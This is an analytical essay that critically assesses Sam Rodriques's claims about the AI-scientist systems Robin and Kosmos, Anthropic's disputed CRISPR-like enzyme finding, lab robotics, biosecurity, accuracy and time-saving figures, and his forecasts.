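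This is weaker evidence against Kosmos than it first appears. All four versions of Albert had the same division of roles and kept notes during a run, so the experiment didn't test whether a shared record helps. The alloy task is also the kind of well-structured problem for which Rodriques recommends older methods. In the virtual worlds, which are closer to his poorly structured spaces, Rowstron and Chadha kept the design fixed and changed only the model, and scores rose sharply over six months. That suggests much of any AI scientist's progress will come from the companies that train the underlying models. Kosmos runs on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with some that Edison trained for particular tasks.

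Anthropic now does its own biology research. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a group formed to see whether general AI models can speed up such discoveries. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the group used about 950 Claude agents to search a huge DNA database. According to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, one agent noticed a pattern of repeats by eye. The repeats lie in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic compares the layout to CRISPR but doesn't know what the system does.

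Anthropic said Claude had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much credit Claude deserves. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The team had studied the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it's more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery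 on its own?* (2026).

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence of what a general model can do alone. Otherwise, Claude found in hours something specialists had worked on for years, though they may have learned much more about it in that time. Either way, agents can easily divide up a search for oddities in a database, so it's a poor test of whether a system can follow one line of reasoning for 12 hours. The dispute may also make it harder to get the recordings Rodriques wants, since labs will hesitate to record their discussions for an AI company that might compete with them.

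Meanwhile, Anthropic is adding specialised parts to Claude Science, its product for researchers. According to R&D World, the product comes with more than 60 databases and connectors, specialist sub-agents and an agent that reviews the work. Anthropic says Claude Science can also use a lab's own tools and data. Edison has been removing hand-made tools while Anthropic adds connections to tools, and the two products are becoming alike. Good access to data still seems necessary, but elaborate instructions for using it seem less necessary with each generation of models.

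### Robots for one-off experiments

Rodriques told Duoto that the biggest opportunities are in reasoning, and he expects useful lab robots to come later.

Rodriques compares lab work to building cars. A company that wants 100,000 cars builds an assembly line of robots that each do one thing. If it changes the size of the wheels, it has to discard some of the robots, and the line can never make a helicopter. Someone building a first car buys a machine shop instead. Rodriques thinks basic research is mostly like building that first car, because a graduate student may do each experiment only once. He is therefore interested in humanoid robots, which could do many different jobs. In 2024 he hoped robots would be using ordinary pipettes and centrifuges within five years, but he thought a robot that could anaesthetise a mouse and inject its tail vein was much further off.

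Andrew Carroll, who worked on plant cells for his doctorate, makes much the same prediction in a 2026 essay. He expects robots to take over the tests that labs run in huge numbers, one type of test at a time, and to do odd jobs only when they can also do plumbing. For one of his own experiments, he cycled to a supermarket, bought a coconut and cracked it open in the lab, because something in fresh coconut water helps plant cells regrow their walls.

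Ginkgo Bioworks is pursuing scale with an autonomous lab where robots have replaced the benches, NPR (2026) reported. Rodriques agrees that AI will be better than people at running many experiments at once, since the hardest thing for a person is often remembering dozens of conditions. Carroll thinks large automated projects may also draw money away from one-off work that robots can't do, because they produce big datasets, which are easy to justify to investors and funders.

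Rodriques's main doubt about robots is about their senses. In his own lab, a broken gasket once leached a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results before anyone knew. When Duoto asked if a robot could diagnose such a fault, he called it a sensing problem. Biologists constantly tilt tubes to the light to see what is in them, and a robot with a camera struggles to do that. Rodriques says evolution has been refining movement and the senses for about 500 million years but human reasoning for only a few million, so he isn't surprised that AI is matching the reasoning first.

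The gasket is an odd example, because the people in the lab didn't sense the chemical either. To find a fault like that, someone has to suspect the equipment and think of a test. An AI could do both, and a person could run the test. So far, though, events have followed the order he expected. Even at Anthropic, human scientists do all the lab work, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Biosecurity

Rodriques grants that anyone who can manipulate biology to cure disease can also make something very dangerous. He told Freethink that FutureHouse evaluates its models for danger before releasing them, tries to mitigate anything particularly dangerous, and is careful about whom it works with. In the short term, he counted on the need for a fairly good wet lab and the right reagents to limit harm.

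He didn't say what the evaluations involve or what result would stop a release. White and colleagues write that Kosmos runs its code in isolated virtual machines, that the agents never see passwords, and that Edison monitors outgoing traffic. These security measures protect drug companies' data, but they wouldn't stop an approved customer from asking for something harmful. Anthropic has at least stated limits for its own lab, which handles no pathogens that can infect humans, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's announcement describes no outside oversight.

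A wet lab is only part of the barrier, because the person using it also needs skill. Written instructions alone have seldom been enough, since much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could supply some of that skill by explaining to someone with modest training why a procedure failed and what to try next. FutureHouse told MIT that it wants to give its agents tacit knowledge so that they can do more sophisticated analyses. Kosmos analyses data and doesn't coach people at the bench, so it may add little to this risk today. But Rodriques also hopes for AI-guided robots that can work in ordinary labs, which would weaken the barrier he described in 2024.

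## What Robin and Kosmos show about his claims

In 2022 Rodriques expected language models to give every lab an expert on the literature within a few years. By March 2025 FutureHouse's models scored well above biologists with doctorates on the LitQA questions, which supports his prediction. But White told Duoto that FutureHouse's five-year goal was to contribute to new discoveries.

Rodriques had also expected AI to be worse at drawing conclusions from existing papers than at suggesting experiments. By 2025 he was surprised at how easily the models did both. Robin and Kosmos provide better evidence of these abilities than a quiz does, because people tested Robin's ideas on living cells and checked a sample of Kosmos's statements one by one. On a quiz, a model can get full marks by repeating what a paper claims, even if the paper is wrong.

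### Robin and macular degeneration

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a leading cause of blindness. The eye's light-sensing cells shed their worn-out tips, and a layer of cells behind them, the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), eats these tips in a process called phagocytosis. Robin's main idea was to treat the disease by increasing phagocytosis.

Robin links three FutureHouse agents: Crow and Falcon, which search the literature, and Finch, which analyses data. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of work. Crow reviewed the disease, Falcon assessed possible drugs, and people in the lab tested ten of them on cultured cells. Finch found that one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and Finch found that ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats,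 was more active. Robin also used the first round's results to propose more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

Robin chose the hypotheses and experiments, analysed the data and made the main figures, while people did all the physical work. The project took two and a half months from the idea of building Robin to a submitted paper. Human analysts who worked from the same raw data later confirmed Finch's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

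*Nature* published the work in May 2026. By then the team had also tested RPE cells taken from human tissue, and Robin had proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. According to *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), nobody had suggested it for this disease. KL001 is the more original idea, but no human has taken it. Ripasudil has been used in patients' eyes, but it blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so the second round mostly found a better drug of a kind that had worked in earlier tests.

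In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team told The Scientist that ripasudil was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. White was pleased that people on Twitter were calling the idea obvious in retrospect, because that meant they believed it.

The lab may not have run exactly the experiment Robin proposed. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin's proposal was to feed the tips of light-sensing cells to RPE cells taken from tissue. The lab used beads and a standard cell line, which were quicker to get. A cell that swallows more beads won't necessarily clear more of the eye's waste. The later tests on human RPE cells resolve the objection about the cells, but not necessarily the one about the beads.

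The same reader suggests testing a few drugs that Robin ranked low alongside those it ranked high. If the low-ranked drugs worked just as often, the ranking would have added nothing. Without such a comparison, it's hard to know how much of the success came from Robin's ranking and how much from choosing a process that many drugs can affect.

Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin can "pre-clinically validate" treatments, which makes ripasudil sound further along than it is. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Nobody has yet shown that making RPE cells eat more slows vision loss in patients.

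### Seven findings from Kosmos

Kosmos works on existing data, so its makers could give it datasets whose answers they already knew. Mitchener and colleagues report three such replications. In data from chilled mouse brains, Kosmos found the same recycling of DNA and RNA building blocks as the human team, with almost identical measurements. In data on perovskite solar cells, it found that humidity during the heating step mattered most, and that cells failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. It also found that the current fell as solvent vapour increased, a result the researchers hadn't reported but later confirmed.

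The third replication concerned wiring maps of neurons from five species. Kosmos found that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, in which most neurons have few connections and a few have very many. This is the weakest of the three tests because the human team's paper was online before the models finished training, but Edison reran Kosmos with older models and got the same main results.

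Mitchener and colleagues count the other four findings as new, although two of them overlap heavily with human work. In one, Kosmos used genetic data to find evidence that a protein called SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart. The method, Mendelian randomisation, relies on people inheriting gene variants more or less at random. If people with variants that raise SOD2 have less scarring, the protein is probably the reason. But scientists had told Kosmos which software to use, and when they ran the analysis themselves, they found SOD2 too, along with 30 of the 31 other proteins on Kosmos's list.

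Kosmos also estimated when the proteins that surround and support a neuron begin to decline as Alzheimer's disease develops. People had already seen the decline, but the way of timing it was new.

The finding that Rodriques chose to describe on Hard Fork concerns type 2 diabetes. Geneticists have linked thousands of DNA variants to the disease, usually without knowing how they affect it. Kosmos received a table of 7,925 variants and had to explain how a protective one might work. It made up its own score for ranking them:

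score = probability that the variant is the cause × (1 + agreement + binding evidence).

Agreement counts how many of three kinds of data point the same way, and binding evidence is worth up to two points, so the maximum score is 1 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 6. One variant, rs9379084, scored 6. Kosmos proposed that this variant makes the protein ATF3 bind more strongly to nearby DNA, which changes the activity of SSR1, a gene that helps the pancreas make insulin.

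The link to ATF3 is weak. Kosmos searched several databases for evidence that any of 12 candidate proteins control the genes near the variant. Only ATF3 passed, with a p-value of 0.042. In 12 independent tests with no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Rodriques had hoped that agents would end this kind of problem. The link to SSR1 is stronger because, in a separate dataset, it was the only gene in the region whose predicted activity was significantly associated with diabetes.

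Rodriques told Hard Fork that the variant was "not in a gene". Mitchener and colleagues call it a missense variant, meaning that it is in a gene and changes the resulting protein. The gene is RREB1, a neighbour of SSR1, so the protection may come from the altered RREB1 protein rather than SSR1. A lab could separate the two explanations by changing one gene at a time, but the published support comes only from other datasets and earlier studies. Rodriques thought this finding was unlikely to lead to a new drug target.

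The most original finding is about ageing. Neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory, are among the first that Alzheimer's disease affects. Kosmos found that in old mice these neurons make less of the enzymes called flippases, which keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell's membrane. When that molecule appears on the outside, immune cells treat it as a signal to eat the cell. Kosmos also found that the genes for this kind of eating were more active in the brain's immune cells.

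A second mouse dataset showed a smaller effect in the same direction, and so did data from people with early Alzheimer's. But the team did much of this checking by asking Edison's own data-analysis agent to test the finished claim. All ten attempts on the mouse data agreed, as did four of five on the human data. This shows the agent is consistent, but it could make the same mistake every time. Gene activity also can't show that immune cells eat these neurons. Edison was still testing the idea in the wet lab when it launched Kosmos in November 2025.

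### What 80% accuracy means

Rodriques told Hard Fork that Kosmos is right about 80% of the time, which he thought was similar to a person. The figure comes from a test in which scientists tried to confirm 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Mitchener and colleagues give no comparable score for reports written by people. They call the evaluators independent, but the people they credit with evaluating Kosmos's output are co-authors, and one is an Edison employee.

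Accuracy depended on the kind of statement. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of statements from data analysis (47 of 55) and 82.1% of those from the literature (23 of 28), but only 57.9% of those that interpreted results (11 of 19). With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy rate for that group could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%.

So Kosmos did about as well with papers as with data, which is better than Rodriques expected in 2022. But the evaluators accepted a literature statement if they found support for it in other papers, and those papers may be wrong or leave out failures. The Robin and Co-Scientist papers both call for better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Rodriques's complaint about the literature still applies, even though the models now read it well.

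If a conclusion depends on four independent statements, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance is about the same for only three statements if they are a data result, a fact from the literature and an interpretation of the two (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579).

Each finding in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so on average about five are wrong. Many of the claims are side details, and a finding can still hold if those are wrong. The errors also aren't independent, since one bad analysis can make several claims wrong. As a result, more findings are entirely free of errors than if the errors were independent, but the others have more errors each. A scientist has to work out which claims the conclusion depends on and check those first.

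### Six months in a day

FutureHouse says on its website, without qualification, that its AI scientist can do in one day what takes human scientists six months. Rodriques told Hard Fork that when he first saw the number, he thought "there is no way that this is true."

Rodriques and Michaela Hinks explain the time estimate in the announcement that accompanied the report by Mitchener and colleagues. Seven scientists each supplied a research objective, and Edison ran Kosmos and sent them the results. Edison then asked the scientists how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their answers averaged 6.14 months.

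Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offer two others. The people behind the three replicated findings had originally spent about four months on each. The third estimate assumes that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, and works 174 hours a month:

(1,500 papers × 0.25 hours + 166 analyses × 2 hours) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months.

On Hard Fork, Rodriques said the six months was how long researchers had taken to make the discoveries that Kosmos repeated. According to his own announcement, they took about four months, and the six months is a guess at how long people would have needed for work that nobody did by hand.

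The third estimate counts effort, whether or not it was useful. An expert with a good question might read 50 papers instead of 1,500. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes" and that this becomes more likely the longer it runs. A run wasted that way would still count as four months of work. In the Alzheimer's project, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the team found the report from the eighth cycle more coherent and rewrote that report's titles and summaries by hand for the final version.

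They also argue that Kosmos casts doubt on METR, an organisation that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, far less than six months. But a Kosmos run consists of about 200 separate tasks, and Edison estimates that a typical analysis would take a person two hours. Coordinating 200 short tasks toward one goal is an achievement, but it is different from completing a single task that takes months.

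None of the three estimates includes the time spent collecting data, which for the ageing study was far longer than the analysis. The oldest mice were 28 months old. If a person would have needed six months to analyse the data, the project would have taken at least 34 months from the birth of those mice, and Kosmos shortened it by about 18%. People also chose the question and prepared the data. Mitchener and colleagues found that Kosmos's results changed with the wording of the question and, in some projects, with how people had processed the data.

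The estimates also leave out checking. Rodriques accepts that scientists must do a lot of it, but he told Hard Fork that checking work is always faster than producing it, "by a lot". He is probably right about data analysis. A run produces three or four main findings, each based on eight or nine agent tasks. If those tasks are all data analyses, a person would need 48 to 72 hours to redo them all from scratch, which is less than two weeks. Literature searches would add to this, but the total would still be well short of four months.

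Rodriques is wrong about findings that need an experiment. Kosmos can propose an explanation for ageing neurons in 12 hours, but testing it in mice could take months or years. Faster analysis leaves researchers with more ideas than they can test.

### An outside test

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), neither of whom works for Edison, used public data to test three hypotheses Kosmos had produced about radiation. They compared each of Kosmos's proposed genes or groups of genes with thousands chosen at random, and concluded that one hypothesis was well supported, one uncertain and one false.

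The false claim was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer. The data covered four types of cell and showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction. About 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. But four points can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08. Four cell types were too few to show much either way, and Kosmos should have checked for this before calling the result a discovery.

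For breast cancer cells, Kosmos named two genes that might predict the response to radiation. One, OGT, did no better than a typical random gene. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39% of random genes equalled. Nusrat and Nusrat treat this as the success, but they tested CDO1 on the same data in which Kosmos had found it. At that rate, about 78 of 20,000 genes would do as well, and a system that searches for strong correlations will naturally return one of them. The result still needs to be tested in a new set of cells.

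The uncertain hypothesis was that a group of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The group ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random groups of genes, but the difference in risk it found was not unusual.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate. The outside test and the 79.4% accuracy figure also both describe the 2025 version of Kosmos, which Edison has since rebuilt. White and colleagues write that research groups at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere helped confirm that it now works "at the level of experts", but they give no new accuracy figure.

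### Customers and forecasts

Drug companies have found Kosmos worth paying for. White and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that several were using it, and the deals with Incyte and Population Health Partners are further evidence of demand. This demand can't yet show that Kosmos finds better drugs, since a candidate chosen in 2026 would still have years of trials ahead.

Companies also sometimes buy a technology long before it makes them more productive. Blekhman cites a study in which about 90% of firms said AI had made no measurable difference over three years. He compares this to computers in the 1980s, whose benefits took more than a decade to appear in economic statistics.

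Rodriques's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. He and White say that in 2023 they expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously, but Robin arrived in less than two.

In 2024 he began telling people that agents would produce most of the scientific community's good hypotheses by 2026 or 2027. He admitted to Hard Fork in December 2025 that he had thought he was exaggerating, but he now considered 2026 ambitious and 2027 realistic. Even 2027 looks too early, because he also said that most labs were probably still working as they always had. For his prediction to come true, those labs would have to change quickly, or agents would have to produce far more good ideas than all of them combined. Agents can easily produce more hypotheses than the labs do, but someone has to test a hypothesis to know that it's good, and nobody keeps a count of the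 good ones.

On the same programme, the hosts asked whether AI-written mathematical proofs were overhyped or underhyped. Rodriques said "probably overhyped". He thought the proofs were a good way to drive progress in AI, but wasn't sure they were useful in themselves.

AI then solved some of the most famous open problems in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. His *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, also with Lean versions. Anyone who took "overhyped" to mean that AI would soon disappoint at mathematics was wrong.

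His doubt about usefulness is harder to settle. The Unique Games proof implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless P = NP. This can save people from looking for better methods, but it doesn't give them one. In biology, the harder question is whether a result is correct. A drug that prevents blindness would obviously be useful, but only testing in patients can show whether ripasudil works, whereas a computer can check a proof.
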